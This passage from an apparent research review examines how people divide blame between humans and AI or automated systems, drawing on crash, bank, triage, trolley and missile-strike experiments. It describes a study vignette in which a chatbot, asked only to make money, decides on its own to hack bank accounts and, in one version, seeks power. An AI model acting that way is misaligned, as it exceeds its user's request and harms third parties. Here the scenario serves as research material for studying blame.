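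Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend the company's permission to test there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Uber was still testing only on that loop. By then it had removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

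Vasquez, the safety driver, seems to fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly. Elish notes that media coverage soon turned to the driver as the cause, and that within days Tempe's police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the driver. Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime, although most of the fixes were to the software and Uber's procedures. But she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have seen Herzberg in time, and company rules banned phone use while driving. The better argument for Elish's view is that Uber had given one person, with little supervision, a task that people are known to do badly. This makes Uber look worse but does little to excuse Vasquez. The lack of charges against Uber isn't evidence of what the public thought, since prosecutors have to consider what they can prove under criminal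 law.

### Two drivers who both make a mistake

In an experiment, the researcher decides what the human and the machine each did, so their effects on blame can be separated in a way that a real accident doesn't allow. When Awad, Levine and colleagues began their work on shared driving, they noted that earlier research pointed to harsher judgment of machines. They found the reverse in crashes where both the driver and the car made mistakes. Their published paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), added two studies to the three in their preprint.

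In these studies, a machine driver with a human monitor resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human driver with a machine monitor resembles Toyota's Guardian. Study 1 also included cars with two human drivers and cars with two machine drivers. In the first three studies, the scores combine judgments of blame with judgments of who caused the death.

In a bad intervention, where the monitor swerves off a safe course and kills a pedestrian, participants blamed whoever swerved. In Study 1, estimated blame was about 19 points out of 100 for a machine that stayed on the safe course and about 83 for one that swerved. Humans received about two points more blame than machines, but this difference was not reliable after a correction for multiple tests.

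The pattern differed for a missed intervention, where the primary driver stays on a deadly course and the monitor does nothing. Both have made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more, mainly because they rated the machine lower when it shared the car with a human. In Study 1, the machine side averaged 68 points when machines filled both roles. A machine driver with a human monitor got 57.2, and a machine monitoring a human driver got 53.4, though the machine did the same thing in each role regardless of its partner. The baseline in Study 2 was a fully automated car with no second driver, which got 75.6 points. A machine driver with a human monitor got 59.5, and a machine monitoring a human got 48.5.

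These results are evidence against the possibility, raised earlier, that people blame the human only because she had the last chance to stop the error. If that were the reason, monitors would get more blame than primary drivers. They got about seven points less in Study 2, and blame for the two roles differed by less than two points in the other studies. Participants also rated humans and machines as about equally competent, both before and after reading about the crash, so a difference in perceived ability doesn't explain the gap in blame between them either.

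The size of the gap varied a lot:

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2017) | 786 from an online work platform | Both drivers fail to save one pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 (May 2017) | 382 from the same platform | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 (November 2016) | 389 from the same platform | Both drivers let five pedestrians die when swerving would have killed one | 3.6 |
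| 4 (January 2019) | 375 from the same platform | A mock news article about a crash like those in Studies 1 and 2 | 10.7 |
| 5 (March 2019) | 2,000, representative of the US population | The same mock article | 2.6 |

(The figure for Study 1 also draws on the cars with two humans or two machines.)

The gap in Study 3 is probably small because many people think it is wrong to swerve into a bystander even to save five others, so it isn't clear that either driver made a mistake. The finding is also a little fragile. Awad and colleagues reported no significant difference in the preprint, but found one in the published analysis, which uses a simpler statistical model and leaves out participants who had judged the car's programmer.

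Study 5 is more of a problem for predicting public reactions. It used the same article and questions as Study 4, so the main difference was who answered. In Study 4, workers on the online platform gave the human about 72 points of blame and the machine about 61. In Study 5, a nationally representative sample gave the human about 69 and the machine about 67. With samples this large, the difference between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance. Awad and colleagues stress that the human got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but the gap in Study 5 was only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The national sample is the better guide to what Americans in general thought in 2019, and its members blamed the two drivers almost equally.

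Awad and colleagues don't settle on a cause for the effect. One possibility they discuss is that people prefer to explain an event by someone's voluntary act rather than by a physical process, and don't know which of the two a self-driving car's behaviour counts as. They also think the effect would make juries too lenient towards manufacturers, so they favour federal safety standards.

### An employee and an AI at a bank

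Readers of Awad's vignettes knew that both drivers had failed. In many workplaces, nobody can tell which member of a team made the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues studied this situation in four experiments with 1,801 participants. The bank's investigators find that a two-person team, or a team of one person and an AI system, has mishandled loan applications, but participants never learn who did what. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. They then used sliders to divide responsibility between the employee and the teammate. The table shows the employee's average share out of 100:

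| Study | The employee | The error | Beside an AI | Beside a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | You | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
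| 4 | You | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(For the largest difference, Nyilasy and colleagues give 14.2 in one place and means that imply 13.2 in another. Their regression fits the smaller figure.)

In all six comparisons, participants gave the employee a larger share of the responsibility beside an AI than beside a human colleague, by roughly 7 to 14 points. The seriousness of the error made little difference. People who imagined being the employee also took on more responsibility beside an AI, although they could easily have blamed it. In Study 1, participants still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI, but this was less than they assigned to a colleague.

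Answers also varied widely around the averages. In Study 2's version with falsified information, the standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) was about 23 points for teams with an AI and 11 for teams of two humans. Most people split the blame almost evenly between two humans when there was no evidence against either, but when one team member was an AI, some put much more of the blame on one of the two, more often the human. An employee in this position can't count on a jury or a manager sharing the average view.

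Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is perceived autonomy, or how much freedom of choice each teammate seems to have. They suggest that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, and so assume that the human was free to question or overrule it. In Study 2, participants also used sliders to compare the teammates' autonomy. They placed the employee at about 70 beside an AI and 53 beside a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point shift in responsibility.

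That leaves more than half of the shift unexplained. The order of the questions also weakens the evidence for the rest. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing responsibility, using similar sliders, so someone who had held the employee responsible might have rated her as more autonomous to be consistent. A stronger test, which Nyilasy and colleagues recommend for future work, would vary how much freedom the AI has and measure whether responsibility shifts with it.

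The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that an AI teammate threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that they respond by admitting mistakes. Participants in Study 3 felt no more threatened by an AI than by a colleague. The second was that people see less of a mind in an AI. Participants did rate the AI as having less of a mind, by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but these ratings didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

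All four experiments concerned loan processing at a bank, so the result may not carry over to hospitals or roads. Nyilasy and colleagues did not publicly commit to a hypothesis and analysis in advance (preregistration). All six comparisons pointed in the same direction, which makes a chance finding less likely, though the first study's result was fairly weak on its own (*p* = 0.036). The measure was also fixed-sum, so the employee's share could rise without anyone thinking worse of her. Awad's separate ratings suggest that people may mostly be thinking less badly of the machine.

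### How this fits with harsher judgment of machines

This is all consistent with the finding that people judge a machine more harshly than a human when each acts alone, because a machine's blame can depend on who else is involved, as in the invented ratings for Astra and the nurse. In Awad's Study 2, the machine's rating was highest when it drove alone, and 16 to 27 points lower when it shared the car with a human who also failed.

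If people hold machines to a higher standard, they should blame a machine that intervenes wrongly more than a human who swerves in the same way, since only the machine makes a mistake in that case. Awad and colleagues found no such difference. However, the solo studies mostly found small differences, and the presence of an innocent human driver may have changed how participants saw the machine.

### Whether the human deserves more blame

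Perhaps people blame the human more because she deserves it. A safety driver has accepted a duty, understands why it matters and can choose to neglect it. Vasquez, who looked at her phone instead of the road, would be the obvious example. A car can't accept, understand or neglect a duty, so on most philosophical accounts it can't deserve any blame. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. On this view, participants who gave the human 17 more points of blame than the machine were, if anything, too hard on the machine.

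This is a good reason to give the human a high blame rating, but it doesn't explain why the machine's rating falls. In Study 1, a machine that stays on a deadly course behaves identically whether its monitor is a human or another machine. If a machine can't deserve blame, it deserves none in either case. If the blame is meant for the company that built it, the company has built the same faulty driver in both. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the human as much as they liked without blaming the machine less. They still rated the machine 11 points lower when the human was the monitor and 15 points lower when the human was the driver.

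One objection to this reply is that when machines fill both roles, the car has failed twice, and participants may have rated each machine higher because of the other's failure. Then 68 would be too high, rather than 57.2 and 53.4 too low. Pairing machines from two different companies would help settle this, because each company would have failed only once.

The bank experiments are more open to the objection. Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split is right, since participants had no evidence against either teammate. But a participant who learns that a loan officer works with an AI may reasonably assume that she is supposed to check its output, which nobody would assume about two equal colleagues. If so, the extra responsibility comes from a duty the story never mentions. Whether that is fair depends on whether she could have checked the output, and in other experiments people blamed drivers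 even for crashes they could not have avoided.

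## The view that blame follows the broken norm, whoever broke it

Perhaps people mostly react to what each party did, rather than having the special reaction to machines, or to the humans who work beside them, that both of these views assume. Suppose Astra and a nurse each score the same patient without seeing the other's score, and under hospital rules, chest pain is always urgent. One follows that rule, the other ignores it, and the patient dies because the hospital averages the two scores. If blame follows the broken norm (the standard that someone should have met), most of it goes to the rule-breaker, and the amount is the same whether that was Astra or the nurse. On this view, humans and machines can get different amounts of blame in experiments, but the differences should nearly disappear when the stories match them on whether they broke a norm, could foresee the harm and acted independently.

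Meier and colleagues tested this view directly in 2025, in three studies with 628 participants. Their vignettes were set in driving, medicine and the military, and each had a human and a machine acting autonomously. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept to it, and the effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, again regardless of which was the human.

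Meier's studies averaged about 210 people each, so they would probably have detected a large bias but could have missed a small one. If each participant judges only one kind of agent, a researcher needs about 1,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one Stojilović and colleagues found for their vague crash story (*d* = 0.16).

That crash experiment supports the norm view with more than its comparison of averages. Stojilović and colleagues found that almost every fact they varied changed blame by a similar amount for the self-driving car and the taxi driver. The exception was intention, which added about 12 points of blame for the driver and 6 for the car. Participants also rated the car and the driver as almost equally autonomous (65.1 and 64.5 out of 100), so on this view they had little reason to blame one more than the other.

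### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied who broke the norm in a story about a chatbot user. The user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that the best way is to break into bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions.

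Fifty participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. They gave the AI much higher scores for causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2), for blame (78.4 against 45.0) and for being able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3). Brown had made an innocent request and only the AI did anything illegal, so these ratings are not strong evidence that people judge machines harshly. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm.

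In the next study, about 160 people read one of three versions. When Brown explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, the ratings reversed, with 86.7 points of blame for him and 47.4 for the AI. When he asked only for money, the AI got 73.7 and he got 49.7, much as in the previous study. The ratings were almost the same (73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Brown) when the AI had started seeking power and chose the goal as well as the means. Participants seem to have cared about who decided to commit the crime, not about whether the AI also chose the goal.

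Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal to autonomy, but Brown also changes from an ordinary user into a "malicious" one when the AI goes from choosing to obeying, so we would expect his blame to rise. The AI's rating is more informative because the AI carries out the same break-in in both versions. Participants still blamed it 26 points less when it was following orders.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for a new group of about 160 people, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Putting the two studies together gives the average blame for a human and an AI in the same position:

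| Position in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other party to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacks the bank under orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asks the other party only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Is asked only for money and decides to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.8 |

These results are mixed for the norm view. When only one party chose the crime, participants blamed that party more, whether it was the human or the AI. But when both knowingly took part, they blamed the human more, whether the human gave the orders or followed them. In every row, participants rated the human at least 20 points more blameworthy than the AI for playing the same part. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups in each row separately, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so the comparison isn't randomised, but the age difference seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

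Other parties also affected how much blame Brown got. In one study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks or never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both cases. With the developer in the story, they blamed the AI about as much as before but blamed Brown less, mainly in the version where he had asked only for money. Brown's blame fell even though, in the new story, he had also left the AI unsupervised.

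In the last study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame dropped from 49.7 to 28.2, while the model got 69.9 and the tool 79.3. They had suggested, after adding the developer, that a new human in the story changes only how people judge the other humans. This result counts against that, since Brown's blame fell without a new human. His request was the same in both versions, and the scales were separate, so participants could blame the model and the tool without blaming him less. So whatever norm he broke by making a careless request doesn't determine how much blame he gets.

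### What makes a machine blameable

If people blame whoever broke a norm, they will blame a machine only if they see it as something that can break one. They don't see a toaster that way, and several experiments have looked for the features that make people see other machines differently.

A robot's autonomy is an obvious factor that could affect who gets blamed. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2019), in *Attributing Blame to Robots*, showed 164 people several workplace accidents that involved both a human and a robot. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), participants usually blamed the human when they read that the human was operating the robot. They were likely to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. This fits the norm view, but a robot's autonomy also affects what the human did. An operator who is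 steering a robot when it hits someone has made a different mistake from a colleague who was only nearby.

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by changing only a label. Their participants read about accidents such as a factory worker impaled by a metal rod moving along a production line. Half the stories called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and half called it a "machine". In two studies with 145 and 143 people, participants blamed the "robot" more than the "machine", by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and credited it with more agency (roughly, the ability to plan and control what it does). The first study also asked about a manager responsible for safety. The label made no difference to how much participants blamed the manager, so blaming the robot more did not mean blaming the manager less.

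Autonomy may matter because people assume that an autonomous system knows what it is doing. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) more directly varied what a robot could know. The robot, Jarvis, manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version has concepts for potatoes and dollars but not for pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version has those concepts too and can reason about what people think, and the most sophisticated also has something like emotions.

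The 347 participants thought it was about equally wrong for each version of Jarvis to use the fertiliser. But they were much less willing to say that the simplest one knew about the danger, and they blamed it much less. Adding emotions made no further difference. So a broken norm was enough for participants to call the act wrong, but not for full blame, which also depended on whether they thought the robot understood the risk. This is close to the condition that Malle and colleagues set for a blameworthy agent. The story is a little inconsistent, though, because it says that even the simplest Jarvis is aware of the pollution risk. Participants who denied that it knew had to disregard what they had just read.

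Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people blame the company less when its robot is more sophisticated. Their results support this more clearly for judgments of wrongness than for blame, where the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). If the difference in blame is real, a firm might be blamed less if it advertised how sophisticated its robots are.

Joo found something similar for perceived mind, which includes feelings as well as thinking. In her first study, 180 people divided the responsibility for cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of African Americans as gorillas. Participants gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility, and the company about 3 points less, for each extra point of mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale.

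That was only a correlation, so Joo ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a personality. In the vaccine story, where participants rated each party separately, they blamed the humanlike AI more but didn't blame anyone else less. In the other experiment, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and some of the 101 participants read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties, and those who read this description gave more to the AI and less to the company. Both differences only just passed a one-tailed test, which is lenient because it looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. In all three studies, participants blamed the AI less than the humans, even when it had a personality.

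An AI may not need much of a mind for people to hold it partly responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. When the system was on rather than off, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash and the AI 47 points more responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. It didn't matter whether the system spoke or just made the steering wheel vibrate. Yet participants firmly agreed that the AI was a tool. The AI also got more credit than blame, and when there was no crash, participants considered it as responsible as the driver.

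In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system was not an AI, and participants did not hold it more responsible when it was on. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary device. The ratings for the device seem to support this, but those for the driver are less clear. The driver's average rating was still 17 points lower when the ordinary device was on. This drop was not reliable in their main statistical model, but the confidence interval they report for it excludes zero. People may therefore hold the driver less responsible partly because there is a working warning system, whether or not it uses AI.

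### When both parties break a norm

The shared-driving experiments fit the norm view well when only one driver made a mistake, since participants mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. Crashes in which both drivers failed to act are harder to explain this way, because Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a machine less for the same omission if it shared the car with a human.

In these experiments, as in those with the bank story, people blamed the norm-breaker when only one party broke a norm, and blamed the human somewhat more when both did. Meier and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because their human and machine each acted autonomously, whereas a driver and a monitor depend on each other, as do a person who gives an order and one who carries it out. But their sample could also have been too small to detect a difference as slight as the one in Awad's representative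 sample.

Meier's finding that blame for one agent lowers blame for the other doesn't explain why, in Awad's first study, a human partner lowered the machine's blame rating more than a second machine did. Blame also doesn't always shift between parties. In Dawtry and Callan's work, the safety manager received the same amount of blame however the equipment was labelled.

### Whether "capacity to prevent" explains the difference

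Someone who holds the norm view can reply that the two omissions were different. In the path model, blame for an unintentional harm depends on whether the agent could have prevented it. Participants may assume that a human driver is better than the machine at noticing danger, or freer to act on it. They would then be applying the same standard to both drivers but blaming them differently because they think the drivers' abilities differ.

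This would rescue the view, but "capacity" can easily become another word for blame. If the only evidence that people saw more capacity in the human is that they blamed her more, no result could count against the explanation. To explain anything, it needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on blame and that predicts who will be blamed more.

The measures used so far have mostly failed to explain the differences in blame. Competence ratings in Awad's studies did not explain them, nor did difficulty ratings in Franklin's. Stojilović and colleagues varied capability directly by describing the car or taxi driver as good or bad at driving, and participants gave the *less* capable ones 4.6 points more blame.

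Stojilović and colleagues think this is because they described general skill rather than the capacity to prevent a particular crash. A skilled driver may be unable to avoid a car that runs a red light, and an unskilled driver arguably shouldn't be on the road. They also point out that trying to prevent the crash reduced blame more for capable agents than for incapable ones, perhaps because participants thought a capable agent's effort was better controlled. The distinction between skill and capacity is sensible, but they drew it after seeing the result. If the capable agents had got more blame, the same descriptions would probably have passed as a good test of capacity.

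The bank story included two measures closer to capacity, and neither explains the blame. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), yet they gave him 39 more points of blame than the AI.

The foreseeability ratings are more suspicious. Participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68.9 when it chose to hack the bank and 51.9 when Brown told it to. An explicit order to break into a bank should, if anything, make the consequences easier to foresee. Participants may have blamed the obedient AI less and then adjusted their other answers to match, as Spellman's criticism of the path model would lead us to expect. Foreseeability is part of capacity in that model, so we can't safely use a foreseeability rating collected alongside blame to explain the blame.

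Another result counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which people excuse a machine because a human can stop it. In the triage experiments, *In the loop, out of sync* reports effectively the same moral responsibility for Astra whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. On the simple version, Astra should have received less blame when the nurse had more power. Every version of the story mentioned the nurse, though, while Awad's all-machine cars had no human driver. People may excuse a machine simply because the story includes a human in its chain of decisions, whatever that person could have done.

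One way to avoid this circularity is to work out each party's capacity from the situation instead of asking participants about it. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) does this for simulated trips in a partly automated car. Its model is based on how unexpected an agent's action was and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If every alternative action would have ended just as badly, the agent had no capacity to prevent the outcome, regardless of how people later assign blame. Both factors affected participants' judgments of responsibility, but so did how much each agent actually contributed, so capacity in this sense explains only some of the judgments.

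Carro and Lagnado's own explanation relies on a narrower kind of capacity, the freedom to refuse. A person ordered to rob a bank can say no, so obeying suggests that she wanted to do it. People may doubt that an AI can refuse. That would explain why the obedient human received 87 points of blame and the obedient AI received 47, although Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought each one had. The explanation fits the crashes less well, because nobody in Awad's cars was giving orders and a machine was as free to swerve when paired with a human as when paired with another machine.

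## Whether harm by acting is blamed more than harm by failing to act

People can break a norm by acting or by failing to act. If observers blame one kind of error more than the other, the blame that an AI and its overseer receive will depend partly on which of them acted.

### Omission bias

People usually judge a person more harshly for causing harm by acting than for letting the same harm happen. Psychologists call this omission bias when the person's knowledge and intentions are the same in both cases.

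Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both endings, John wants Lendl to fall ill, and Lendl does. Of the students, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as worse.

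In another story, a witness gets an innocent driver fined, either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet. Of the students, 68% were more lenient when she kept quiet. Among those who rated the two differently, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the students also said that, as jurors, they would make John pay Lendl more for recommending the dressing than for staying silent.

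These students saw the endings side by side, and some critics suspected that the effect depended on the comparison. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 American online workers who each read only one ending of each story. The workers still judged the act as more immoral (*d* of about 0.46) and assigned more responsibility to the person who acted (*d* of 0.40 to 0.53). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports an average effect of 0.45, with larger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The true average could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and the studies show some signs of publication bias, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

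The best-known evidence about decisions comes from a 1990 vaccination experiment, described in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would improve the child's chances, but most people's limit was well below 9. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. The original paper, *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990), also reports that people were even more reluctant when the danger fell on a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who belonged to the group.

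Connolly and Reb question whether this reluctance has much to do with omissions in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. According to Jamison and colleagues' summary of the criticism, many people have fixed beliefs about vaccines, and the task makes them weigh small probabilities when a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be clearer. These objections don't apply to the tennis story, which involves neither vaccines nor probabilities.

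### Why people blame acts more

The students in Spranca's study mostly explained their ratings by causation. Of the 26 who were more lenient towards John's silence and gave a clear answer about causes, 22 said that he played a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified the difference in their ratings. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" when he stays silent. Spranca and colleagues think this is a mistake, because Lendl would have ordered something else if John had spoken up, so his silence made just as much difference as his advice.

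A later experiment suggests what the students may have meant. A soldier who wants to avoid a dangerous mission makes sure that a radio message doesn't arrive. In one ending, he notices that the antenna is pointing the wrong way and leaves it. In the other, he is blocking the antenna by standing next to it and doesn't move. He does nothing in either case, but 14 of 27 participants thought it was worse to stand in the way, and none thought the opposite. If he had been somewhere else, the message would have got through in the second ending but not in the first. People seem to ask what would have happened if the person had not been there, whereas Spranca and colleagues think they should ask what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

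Intention is another possible explanation, since someone who acts may seem to want the harm more. To test this, Spranca and colleagues changed the tennis story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 36 participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same whether or not he got to speak. Ten of those 33 still thought it was more immoral to make the recommendation, and none thought it was less so. Intention therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it in ordinary life. When Jamison's participants read only one ending, they saw more intention in the act than in the silence, and people who hear about a real accident also hear only one ending.

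A third explanation is that most people accept a strict norm against doing harm and a weaker norm in favour of preventing it. The vaccine experiment offers some support for this, because participants became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Baron and Ritov attribute this to loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), but a norm against harming someone who would otherwise have been safe explains it equally well.

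If that norm is correct, "bias" is the wrong word. Philosophers disagree about whether it is. Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer hold that the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance in itself, while Frances Kamm and others defend the distinction. Spranca and colleagues side with Bennett and Singer, and argue that the defenders ultimately rely on intuitions about cases, which could be products of the same bias. But their own view is also open to objection, because it implies that a doctor who gives a treatment with a 15% risk of brain damage, to prevent a disease with a 20% risk, bears no special responsibility if the treatment causes the damage. One of their participants, who had to choose between these two risks, disagreed: "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

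### A robot at the switch

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues were the first to compare how people judge humans and robots in such cases. They ran two online experiments with 316 people, using a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. A train with failed brakes is about to kill a group of miners. A repairman, or in other versions an advanced repair robot, can divert the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner.

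Participants blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for leaving it on course, as omission bias would predict, even though diverting it saved lives. They did the opposite with the robot, blaming it more for leaving the train on course. They also expected the robot more than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more than him if it didn't.

An early attempt to repeat this in Japan failed, but it differed from the American study in several ways. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports a later study that matched the American one more closely, with 503 Japanese participants, followed by a variant run in Japan and the United States at the same time. People in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene, even though Japanese and American participants differed somewhat in what they thought a robot should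 do.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man would hesitate to send a train towards someone, and so they partly excuse him. They find it harder to imagine a robot hesitating. This explanation doesn't require different norms for robots and humans, which fits earlier American work that found the same difference in blame when participants held both to the same norm.

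### A missile strike

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, used a plot from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is inside the blast zone. The researchers recruited 720 American online workers, who read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. The table shows how many of the participants in the analysis called the decision morally wrong:

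| Who decided | Launched | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 15% | 26% |
| AI or drone | 28% | 20% |

Blame followed a similar pattern. On a 100-point scale, cancelling rather than launching increased blame for the pilot by about 14 points more than for the machines. In a second study, with an AI as the only machine, the difference was about 19 points. Participants in the follow-up studies thought launching was equally obligatory for all three, so different norms for humans and machines don't explain the result.

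Malle and colleagues point to the chain of command instead. A pilot who launches has an excuse because he is carrying out an approved order, while a pilot who cancels is defying one. Participants may have seen the machines as further outside the hierarchy, with less excuse for launching and less to answer for if they cancelled. To test this, they wrote a version in which the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, which fits this explanation, but the change was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

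In the mine case, people blamed the robot more than the man for leaving the train alone, but in the missile case they blamed the pilot more than the machines for not firing. These results rule out the simple rule that people want machines to act and allow humans to hold back. However, cancelling the strike could itself count as an intervention, since it was already approved and about to happen. In that case, participants blamed the pilot for acting.

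The results also leave out many participants. Malle and colleagues excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone, because their comments showed that they didn't accept it as a moral agent. In the mine experiments, about a third of American and 16% of Japanese participants rejected the robot on similar grounds. Setting these people aside makes sense for studying how the rest judge a machine's choices, but they are also members of the public, and most of those who rejected the AI or the drone gave it little or no blame.

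### From dilemmas to ordinary errors

In a dilemma, every option violates some norm. The repairman must either kill one miner or let several die, so anyone who blames him for doing nothing is taking a position on which is worse. An AI that overlooks a patient's internal bleeding faces no such conflict, because raising the alarm would help the patient and harm nobody.

The robot in the mine also knows what is about to happen and decides what to do. In the path model of blame, observers then ask whether its reasons were good. An AI that never detected the bleeding had no reasons for ignoring it, so observers would have to ask whether it should have detected it and whether it could have. Komatsu's explanation, that people can't imagine why a robot would hesitate, doesn't obviously apply here. The missile study may be more useful, because it suggests that blame for the same decision depends on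 who had the authority to make it, and hospitals have hierarchies too.

The original research on omission bias has a related weakness as a guide to AI oversight, because John intends the harm and it isn't his job to protect Lendl. One student excused John's silence because he had no responsibility to warn an opponent. Some of those who thought the witness's silence was as bad as a lie said that she had a duty to tell the truth. A hospital installs a monitoring system to detect problems and pays a doctor to check the system's work. People may therefore be less lenient towards the system or the doctor for failing to act than they were towards John.

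Few experiments outside dilemmas have compared blame for an AI's acts with blame for its failures to act. Awad's study of car crashes comes closest. Human and machine monitors both got more blame for swerving into a pedestrian than for failing to swerve away from one. But when the monitor failed to swerve, the main driver had made the same mistake, which could also have lowered the monitor's blame. Most other experiments include only one kind of error. For example, the farm robot Jarvis always uses the risky fertiliser, and no version of theScenario has it fail to act, such as by missing a leak.

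### One patient, four errors

Suppose an AI manages a patient's blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. A doctor oversees the AI. In all four cases below, the patient bleeds and suffers permanent harm. In the top row, the AI works alone, and the doctor has no chance to step in.

| Who erred | By acting | By failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | It orders ten times the correct dose. *Evidence: many experiments on machines that cause harm by acting, mostly with no matching omission.* | It misses a blood test that shows internal bleeding. *Evidence: dilemmas and car crashes.* |
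| The overseer | The doctor overrides the AI's correct order and enters ten times the dose. *Evidence: crashes in which a human monitor swerves off a safe course.* | The doctor approves the AI's order for ten times the dose. *Evidence: crashes in which a human monitor fails to step in, and the triage experiments with Astra.* |

The theories make different predictions about blame for the AI. If omission bias extends to machines, people will blame the AI more for the overdose, where it looks like the only cause, than for the missed test, where the drug was already doing the damage. If people judge a monitoring system mainly by whether it does its job, the two errors should seem about equally bad. The mine experiments might suggest that people would blame an AI especially harshly for doing nothing, but only if the result holds outside dilemmas.

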